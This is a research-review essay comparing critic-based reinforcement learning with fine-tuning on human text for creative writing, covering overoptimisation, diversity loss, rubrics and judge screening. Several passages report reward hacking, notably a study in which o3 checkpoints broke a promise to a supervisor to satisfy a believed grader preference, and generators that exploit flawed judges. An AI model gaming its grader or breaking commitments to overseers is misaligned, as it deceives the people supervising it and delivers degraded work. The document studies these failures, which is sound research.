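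Variety can disappear even if the critic is right. Suppose a story has ten possible endings, equally likely at first, and the critic scores one of them 0.2 higher than the rest. With β at 0.05, Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the ideal generator multiplies that ending's probability relative to the others by e^(0.2/0.05) = e⁴, or about 55, which raises its share from 10% to 86%. The ending may be a little better, but people who read many of the stories would prefer a mixture.

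An experiment in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) shows the effect. The researchers built a model that solved database problems in five distinct styles, trained it with GRPO, and sampled 32 answers to each question. All five styles appeared before training, but afterwards most answers used a single style, even though training included the usual KL penalty.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* attributes much of the sameness in model-written stories to post-training, both fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning from preferences. It cites earlier findings that help from a language model can make one person's story seem more creative while making a group's stories more alike. It proposes continuing pretraining on creative writing, then rewarding groups of drafts for differing from one another while meeting a basic standard of quality. Scoring drafts as a group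 addresses sameness that a judge can't detect from a single draft. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) also studies low diversity in model-written stories.

A habit can also spread from one model to the next. In 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traced a rise in mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward that favoured creature words. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the reward was used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. The habit spread to responses that didn't use the personality, and OpenAI suspects that later training reused outputs containing the words. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the habit again.

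The house-style bonus from the worked example appears here in a commercial product. People noticed it because "goblin" is a rare word. A slight excess of hopeful endings would be much harder to spot. It is less clear whether critics also make different companies' models more alike. Judges from several companies share a preference for model-written prose, so training against any of them might push generators in a similar direction, but this is an inference, not a measured effect.

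### Learning what the grader wants

In the worked example, the generator finds the critic's bias by accident, through sampling. A more capable generator might instead act on what it believes about the critic. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

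When the same behavior satisfies both users and the grader, a model that serves its users acts the same as one that serves its grader. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required a certain tool, which the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use.

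The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 tests of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or leadership, on average, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Conflicts between users and leadership showed much less change, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority.

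None of these tasks involved prose, and a writing critic may give a generator fewer clues than a set of unit tests. But the result affects how far the older curves apply, because Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a critic deliberately and warned that their laws might not hold for models that could.

### Refreshing the critic

New reader labels on the generator's current drafts can correct a critic that is scoring texts unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues estimate from their curve that if the generator covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained critic for each, the final gain rises by βd log k. Going from one critic to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. They calculated this rather than testing it, and they assumed that each new critic is as good as the first. By the same calculation, retraining the critic doesn't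 reduce the loss from ordinary noise in the scores.

RLAC failed when its validator gave random answers, which suggests that the new labels have to come from outside the loop. Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubrics and the generator together risks feedback loops and gradual drift in the criteria.

### An independent judge

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the generator every 20 steps. If one judge is always stricter by the same amount, its score curve is lower but has the same shape. A rise in the training judge's score while the stronger judge's score falls is a warning sign, because a fixed difference in strictness can't cause it. The method also counts the criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects, which can help a developer locate the problem.

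*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and looks for unanimous verdicts on each criterion. These models agreed with expert graders in medicine and science about as well as such experts agree with one another. But the panel and the training judge apply the same rubric, so differences between their verdicts reveal errors in applying it, not flaws in the rubric itself.

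This safeguard can fail, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Their training judge and gold standard came from different companies, yet both scores rose together while the outputs became useless. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that all is well, though a widening gap is still good evidence of a problem. The reward should also exclude the second judge's scores, or the generator will learn to exploit that judge too.

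### Rubrics aimed at the best drafts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a critic's errors harm training mostly when they concern the best drafts. In their analysis, training gives a draft that the critic ranks at percentile u (from 0 to 1) a weight proportional to e^(u/β). As training optimizes harder for the critic's ranking, β shrinks and nearly all the weight moves to the top-ranked drafts. If a critic ranks the best 40% of drafts in reverse order and the rest correctly, then by their formula the trained generator's win rate against the starting model rises from 50% to about 70% as β shrinks, then falls toward 60%. If the critic instead reverses the worst 40%, the win rate still approaches 100%.

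Their remedy is to build rubrics by comparing excellent responses. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric, reads the two highest-scoring responses from a pool, and adds criteria that separate them. The process then repeats. In a test on medical questions, the trained generator's win rate against a stronger model was 21.7% with the first rubrics, 22.4% after one comparison of good responses, 26.5% after one comparison of great ones, and 34.4% after four comparisons of great and varied ones. In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed the downturn but didn't prevent it.

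Even with the best set of refined rubrics, the response that GPT-4.1 preferred scored higher in only 49.2% of pairs of strong responses, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so the win rates measure how closely responses match its preferences. Scores on HealthBench's expert criteria also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

A badly made rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o picked the better of two responses 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with one written from the prompt alone. Its accuracy was 67.6% with rubrics made by *Chasing the Tail*'s method and 73.3% with rubrics made by their own. When more than two of eight sample responses satisfy a criterion, their method splits it into narrower ones. It also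 removes duplicates and reduces the weight of criteria that tend to agree.

The method also discards criteria that favour a weak model's response over GPT-4o's. This is reasonable for the test's questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, but in fiction it could produce a rubric that favours GPT-4o's habits.

### A limit on distance from the starting model

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The generator moved less far from its starting point, but its gold-standard score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the generator exploited the judge at every one. Limiting the distance therefore helps only if the developer knows roughly where the gold-standard score starts to fall. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the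 allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger allowance risks overoptimisation, and a smaller one leaves some of the critic's useful signal unused.

The form of the penalty also affects variety. The usual form, reverse KL, averages over what the trained generator writes, so it only weakly penalizes the loss of a style. If a model that used five styles equally shifts to using only one, reverse KL rises to log 5, or about 1.61, and no higher. Forward KL averages over what the starting model wrote and grows without limit as the other four styles disappear. In *The Choice of Divergence*, switching to forward KL preserved much more of the original range of styles.

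### Human spot checks

People can catch failures that every judge in the loop misses. Liu and colleagues found the refusals by reading outputs that two strong judges had rated highly. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in the company's coding tool. Neither case shows how often spot checks work, but in both the reward had encouraged the fault that people found.

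A small random sample of drafts will usually include an example of any common fault. If 5% of drafts have a fault, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them 92% of the time. The reader still has to recognise the fault, and can notice a loss of variety only by reading several drafts for the same prompt. Checks also have to happen early enough for developers to act on the results. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins only after its next model had started training.

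### Screening judges before training

Developers can also look for a judge's weaknesses in advance. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that a weakness matters only if the generator writes something that exploits it. They define a flaw's *exposure* as the rate at which the starting generator produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. If 10% of a generator's stories end with a moral and the judge wrongly rewards 30% of those, the exposure is 3%. A flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 1% of stories has an exposure of 0.9%, so the moral is the more urgent problem.

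The researchers tested this on mathematics problems by fine-tuning a small model to produce 14 known kinds of bad answer at different rates. In the 12 main runs where the generator came to exploit its judge, the flaw with the highest exposure always took hold first. The flaw that the judge accepted most often was first in only six of those runs. Exposure predicted later changes less well, since a second flaw sometimes replaced the first.

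Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because GRPO gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are rewarded. In a group of eight, the advantage is +2.65 if only one answer is rewarded, but +0.58 each if six are. On a hard problem, a bad answer that fools the judge is often the only one rewarded, so it has a large effect on the generator. Writing prompts on which the generator rarely satisfies the judge might carry the same risk.

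Screening works only for flaws that someone thought to look for and that the starting generator already produces. Without the added fine-tuning, bad answers were so rare that no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The refusals that Liu and colleagues found took hold much later than that, so a sample from the starting generator might have contained none.

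## Critic rewards compared with training on human text

Fine-tuning on human text avoids most of the problems just described because there is no critic for the generator to exploit. To find out what a critic adds, researchers would have to train the same starting model both ways, with the same prompts and similar compute, and have readers compare the outputs without knowing which method produced them. Each comparison below meets only some of these conditions.

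### Very long texts

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with three rewards to train Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of several thousand words. The first reward is highest when a draft's length falls within a range that a language model has estimated for the request. The second comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between texts, and the third checks the format and penalizes repetition. Training ran for 150 steps on 64 GPUs, with drafts of up to 14,000 tokens.

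They started once from the released model and once from a copy they had pretrained further on 30 billion tokens, about 85% of them from novels and other long fiction and non-fiction. For comparison, they also fine-tuned both starting models on example texts. The table gives Elo ratings on Arena-Write, where a judge compares each model's responses to 100 writing requests with those of six other models. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

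| Training | From the released model | After further pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example texts | 964 | 971 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a written plan | 1221 | 1447 |
| Reinforcement learning, without a plan | 668 | – |

The further pretraining added 226 points under reinforcement learning but only 7 under fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the examples limits fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning can benefit from a stronger starting model.

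The last row complicates that conclusion. In the successful version, the generator writes a long plan before its answer, and the judge sees only the answer. Without the plan, reinforcement learning finished almost 300 points behind fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples apparently contained no plans, so the comparison may measure the value of planning as much as the value of a critic. On WritingBench, the released model scored 8.08 out of 10 after fine-tuning and 8.12 after reinforcement learning with a plan, practically a tie. The paper compares the 8.08 with a score of 8.69, but the 8.69 came from the version with further pretraining.

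The fine-tuning examples came from chatbot conversations and long texts written by other language models, not from human text, so the experiment compares training with a critic to imitating model output. The two methods also used different prompts, and the paper doesn't report matching their compute. The Arena-Write judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which the team had also used to build its reward model, so the ratings may partly reflect preferences the two models share. Human raters favoured the final model over DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, but they didn't compare it with the fine-tuned versions.

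### Chinese greetings

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the New Year or the purchase of a car. They compared fine-tuning with rewards from two kinds of critic. Writing greetings is a much smaller task, but here people judged both methods.

The first critic is a reward model trained on 7,896 preference pairs. To make the pairs, one model argued for the merits of each greeting, a second listed its faults, a third weighed the two cases and a fourth checked the reasoning. Without the model that argued for the merits, the system recognized only 7.4% of good greetings. Without the one that listed faults, it accepted every greeting, including the bad ones.

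The second critic is a judge whose instructions improve through a contest with another model. That model writes bad greetings that are hard to recognize, and the judge tries to identify them. Whichever loses the round receives feedback and revises its approach. The judge also practises on real greetings with known labels, so that it doesn't learn only its opponent's methods. It gives a reward of 1 for a good greeting and 0 for a bad one.

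Twenty-two trained evaluators, who worked separately from the research team, scored the greetings from 1 to 3 on five qualities. The first two columns give the percentage of greetings whose weighted average score was at least 2.

| Training | Popular occasions | Ordinary occasions | Creativity (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | 53.8 | 1.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 90.0 | 86.2 | 2.37 |
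| Fine-tuning, then reward model | 94.6 | 91.2 | 2.42 |
| Fine-tuning, then judge | 93.0 | 90.2 | 2.35 |
| Judge alone | 95.0 | 92.4 | 2.65 |

The judge worked best when the generator hadn't been fine-tuned first, and its advantage was clearest in creativity. Fine-tuning may have drawn the generator toward standard phrases, leaving fewer unusual greetings for the judge to reward. But the reward model needed a fine-tuned generator, because training with it on the original model didn't converge.

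All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 greetings per model. If so, the judge's lead over the reward model on popular occasions is two greetings. Its lead of five or six points over fine-tuning is more convincing. The starting model was the same throughout, but Wei and colleagues describe the data for the critics and not the examples for fine-tuning, so it's hard to say how useful those examples were for training.

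People had also shaped the critics, because the labels came from records of which greetings users had opened and copied most often. On 2,000 greetings labelled this way, the four-model system agreed with the labels 87.6% of the time and the judge 85.5%. The judge accepted nearly all the popular greetings but also about 27% of the unpopular ones. As in Writing-Zero and EvoLM, the more accurate critic did not train the better generator.

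### Retold stories

Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) did use human-written examples in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*. In their task, the model writes a new ending for a five-sentence story whose second sentence has been changed. For example, if two classmates now secretly hate each other instead of liking each other, an ending in which they marry no longer follows.

The researchers fine-tuned three small models on story endings written by people, then trained fresh copies using rewards from judges. The judges applied literary critic Tzvetan Todorov's theory that a story moves through five stages: a stable situation, a disruption, recognition of the disruption, an attempt to repair it, and a new stable situation. One reward was an overall rating. The other, called narrativity, depended on how many of these stages the story contained.

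Gemini 3 Flash then gave each ending three ratings from 1 to 3, for whether it was logical, whether its events were connected, and whether it kept the stages of the original story. The table averages each ending's lowest rating, since a story that fails on any one of these is a poor retelling.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.08 | 1.94 | 2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on human endings | 2.26 | 2.32 | 2.21 |
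| Overall rating (judge: M-Prometheus) | 2.40 | 2.02 | 2.33 |
| Narrativity (judge: Selene) | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.43 |

The narrativity reward beat fine-tuning on all three models, though the human endings still scored higher, at 2.81. A badly chosen reward could be worse than no training. Llama's score fell to 1.76 when Selene supplied the overall rating instead. Moving M-Prometheus from a three-point to a five-point rating scale made Llama's endings more logical but lowered its score for keeping the original's stages from 2.59 to 2.06. Liu and colleagues tried several rewards and compared them on the same test, so the best reward's lead is probably a little too large.

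Gemini also applied the same criteria as the judges, which favours the models trained to meet those criteria. The researchers didn't check Gemini's ratings of the trained models against human ratings. On 200 endings that two of the researchers annotated, its agreement with them on the lowest rating was only fair, with a kappa of about 0.3.

The fine-tuned models had learned to change very little. Their endings often repeated the original wording, and they scored about 0.8 for overlap with the human endings, on a measure where an identical text scores 1. The human endings must therefore have kept much of the original wording too, so the models were imitating the cautious edits in their training examples.

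*StoryAlign* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with comparisons judged by a model. A widely used method of scoring stories with a language model picked the better of two model-written stories 94% of the time, but only 54% of the time when one story was written by a human. Fine-tuning on good human prose should make a generator's output more like human prose, so a model judge may be least reliable when the fine-tuning has worked best.

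### Fine-tuning on an author's books

Human readers provided the strongest evidence for training on human text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of at most 450 words. The writers had no time limit and received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt.

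In the first part of the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. In the second, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write that author's passages from the descriptions. They left the passages that the writers' excerpts were based on out of the training data.

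The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. When judging style, they also saw the real author's passage. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's excerpt, with the study's odds ratios in brackets.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
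| Expert writers, quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Expert writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers, quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

The percentages for the prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. An odds ratio here is the odds of choosing the machine divided by the odds of choosing the human. If the machine is chosen 74% of the time, those odds are about 2.85 and 0.35, and the ratio is about 8.

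After fine-tuning, experts went from clearly disliking the machine's prose to modestly preferring it on quality and strongly preferring it on style. Their 58% preference on quality has an uncertainty range of about 52% to 63%, so it is real but could be slight. General readers already preferred the machine's prose before fine-tuning, although they hardly agreed with one another about individual excerpts.

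The improvement seems to have come partly because fine-tuning removed features typical of machine prose. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject the excerpts that the detector scored as most likely to be machine-written. Clichés accounted for 16% of that link before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. GPT-4o had already been through OpenAI's post-training, so fine-tuning on the books may have undone some of that training's effects.

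The study's baseline is prompting, with models from 2024, rather than training with a critic. It shows that training on human text can fix faults that detailed instructions couldn't, but a good critic might have fixed them too. The two columns also differ in more than fine-tuning. The first averages three models over 50 authors, while the second covers one model and 30 authors, with a single excerpt from each fine-tuned copy. Because the instructions described what should happen, the test measures prose more than the ability to invent a story.

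### A judge in pretraining

Pretraining involves far more copying of human text than fine-tuning does. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, adds a judge to pretraining. The method splits each document into a beginning and the next 128 tokens. Ordinary pretraining would make those tokens more probable, whatever their quality. Instead, the generator writes up to 16 continuations, and a judge compares them. In some versions, the judge also considers the document's original continuation and a stronger model's rewrite of it. DPO then trains the generator toward the best candidate and away from the worst.

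The researchers mostly continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, chose the model's continuations over those of the starting model 86.3% of the time after training for quality, compared with 49.0% after ordinary pretraining on the same documents. The average score on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which don't depend on the judge, rose from 47.6 to 50.8 with the new method and fell to 46.8 with ordinary pretraining.

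In the quality run, the same judge with the same instructions both trained and evaluated the model, so 86.3% is probably too high. In a smaller experiment with eight continuations per document, the win rate was 84.3% after training with gpt-oss-120B and 72.1% after training with a fine-tuned Llama judge. Since gpt-oss-120B evaluated both, 72.1% is the safer estimate of what a judge adds. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than ordinary pretraining, so these comparisons aren't at equal compute.

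The safety experiments include a more closely matched comparison. In two versions, the judge chose between one rewrite and one of the generator's own continuations. The generator's win rate for quality was 49.0% when it learned only to imitate the winner, and 60.2% when DPO also pushed it away from the loser. Much of the advantage over imitation therefore seems to come from learning what to avoid.

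The human continuation still helped a little. With 16 of the generator's own continuations as candidates, the win rate was 71.1%, and adding the human one raised it to 73.6%. The human text matters more at the start of training, when the generator's own attempts are poor and the judge usually picks the original or the rewrite. In the run for factual accuracy, the judge used the human continuation as evidence to look for false statements. The average on tests of factual accuracy reached 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary pretraining.

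### The human input that remains

These methods still depend on people, even if names such as "Zero" can make them sound independent. People labelled the pairs used to train the reward model in *LongWriter-Zero*, although its abstract describes training without any annotated data. The table lists what each method takes from people and what a model supplies instead. "Standard" means the generator had the usual pretraining, mostly on human text.

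| Method | Pretraining text | Prompts | Example texts | Preference labels | Criteria | Judge's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on books (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Standard | Descriptions of passages, by GPT-4o | An author's complete works | None | None | No judge |
| LongWriter-Zero (Wu and colleagues) | Standard, plus 30 billion tokens, mostly books | Users' requests | None | Pairs labelled by people | Rules for length and format | Trained on the labelled pairs |
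| Judge for greetings (Wei and colleagues) | Standard | Users' requests | None | Clicks and copies | Revised by models | Existing model with new instructions |
| Retold stories (Liu and colleagues) | Standard | Short human stories | None | None | Todorov's theory | Existing model built for evaluation |
| *Rewarding Creativity* (Li and colleagues) | Standard | Plots and outlines | Used for fine-tuning first | Over 4,000 pairs, by screenwriters | Four qualities | Trained on the labels and on Gemini's analyses |
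| Corrected log-probability (Wang and colleagues) | Standard | From a curated set | Curated texts | None | None | Two copies of the generator, one fine-tuned |
| TAIScore | Standard | Writing requests | None | None | Four questions from the researchers | Existing model, frozen |
| EvoLM | Standard | Mixed requests | None | None; uses the age of drafts | Written by the model in training | Existing model, frozen |
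| RL-XAR | Standard | Human texts with a part missing | Expert passages, to adjust the rubrics | None; assumes the expert is better | Learned from the expert passages | Existing model, frozen |
| Judge in pretraining (Tan and colleagues) | Human documents, with a judge | Beginnings of documents | Original continuation, in some runs | None | Short instructions | Existing model, frozen |

"None" in the table means that the developer collected no new data. The makers of an existing judge model trained it on human text, and usually on people's judgements as well. A method with "None" under preference labels still relies on those judgements, and the developer can't easily find out who made them.

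Other projects combine human stories with a judge. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses 25,000 highly rated Reddit stories and a Gemini judge that picks the better of two stories for reinforcement learning. The judge's instructions include an unusual warning not to prefer a story merely for being shorter, although judges more often favour longer text.

### Cost

New human writing costs much more than new human judgments of writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their experts $75 to write one excerpt and the same amount to judge the quality of ten pairs. A developer who has to commission all the human input can therefore afford far more labels to train a critic than examples to train a generator.

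Training on human text can be inexpensive when the books already exist. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-4o on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes legal costs and the editing needed to turn raw output into a book. The researchers argue that US law shouldn't treat training a model to imitate one author's copyrighted books as fair use, and a court that agreed could make the books far more expensive to train on.

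Fine-tuning also takes less computation, because the generator doesn't have to write drafts and no judge has to read them. For the retold stories, it finished in fewer steps than reinforcement learning on every model, though no run took more than about four hours on one GPU. Making fewer comparisons reduces the computation needed for judging, but may also lower quality. When Tan and colleagues compared each of 16 continuations only with the original, instead of comparing every pair, the number of comparisons fell from 136 to 16 and the win rate for quality fell from 73.6% to 59.6%.

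### Variety and control of style

A critic tends to narrow what a generator writes. In LongWriter-Zero, for example, the generator began opening texts with phrases such as "Early morning" because the reward model scored them well. It also repeated passages with small changes to reach the required length, and inserted impressive words that added nothing.

The greetings are a partial exception. The generator's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words, rose from about 0.7 to 1.6 while it trained with the judge. But more varied wording doesn't guarantee more varied ideas. Liu and colleagues describe their judge-trained stories as more diverse, but their figures show only that the endings differ from the human ones. A model that gave every story the same strange ending would look just as diverse on that measure. None of these comparisons counts how many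 different texts a model produces for one prompt.

Fine-tuning on one author also narrows a generator's output, but toward a voice the developer chose. Thirty models fine-tuned on different authors have distinct voices, whereas thirty generators trained with the same critic would probably drift toward a single style.

Examples are also the better way to convey a style that nobody can fully describe. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, the prompted models had 20 sample passages and a written description of each author's style, but expert readers still disliked their imitations. The readers preferred the machine's excerpts only after the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on whole books. The rubrics in RL-XAR, by comparison, led a generator to overdo some features of literary prose.

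Critics are better suited to qualities that a developer can state, such as a length limit or a ban on certain content. Tan and colleagues changed the purpose of pretraining largely by changing the judge's instructions and the documents. With fine-tuning, they would have needed a new set of examples. Training for safety raised the average score on safety tests from 76.9 to 91.1, though quality improved less than in the run that trained for quality.

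### The ceiling on quality

The fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o beat expert writers by imitation alone, but this doesn't show that imitation can surpass its examples. The models learned from authors who included Nobel, Booker and Pulitzer winners, while the expert writers were writing students working in someone else's style. Readers compared the models' excerpts with the students' and never compared the models with the real authors on quality. The result shows that a model can get close enough to very good text to beat good writers.

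LongWriter-Zero suggests that weak examples limit how much a model can improve. Its fine-tuned models gained almost nothing from 30 billion more tokens of pretraining, probably because they were still learning to reproduce the same machine-written examples. A model trained with a critic has no fixed text to match, so a better starting model can keep earning higher rewards. The improvement ends when the generator starts to exploit the critic, which may happen early or late depending on the critic.

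Using both methods in sequence doesn't always give better results. Fine-tuning first made the judge-trained greetings slightly worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, each stage helped. Qwen2.5-7B's average score over the six parts of WritingBench rose from 57.7 to 68.0 after fine-tuning on curated texts, and to 71.5 after further training with the corrected reward. However, they used half of the texts for fine-tuning and the other half for reinforcement learning. They don't report a model fine-tuned on all of them, so some of the last 3.5 points might have come from training on more examples.

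The most informative comparison would use the same expert text for both training methods. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a generator on a set of novels and train another with rubrics learned from those novels. Expert readers would then compare the two models' writing with each other and with the novelists' own pages. RL-XAR provides a method for training the second copy, and Chakrabarty and colleagues provide a design for the expert evaluation, but neither study combined the two.
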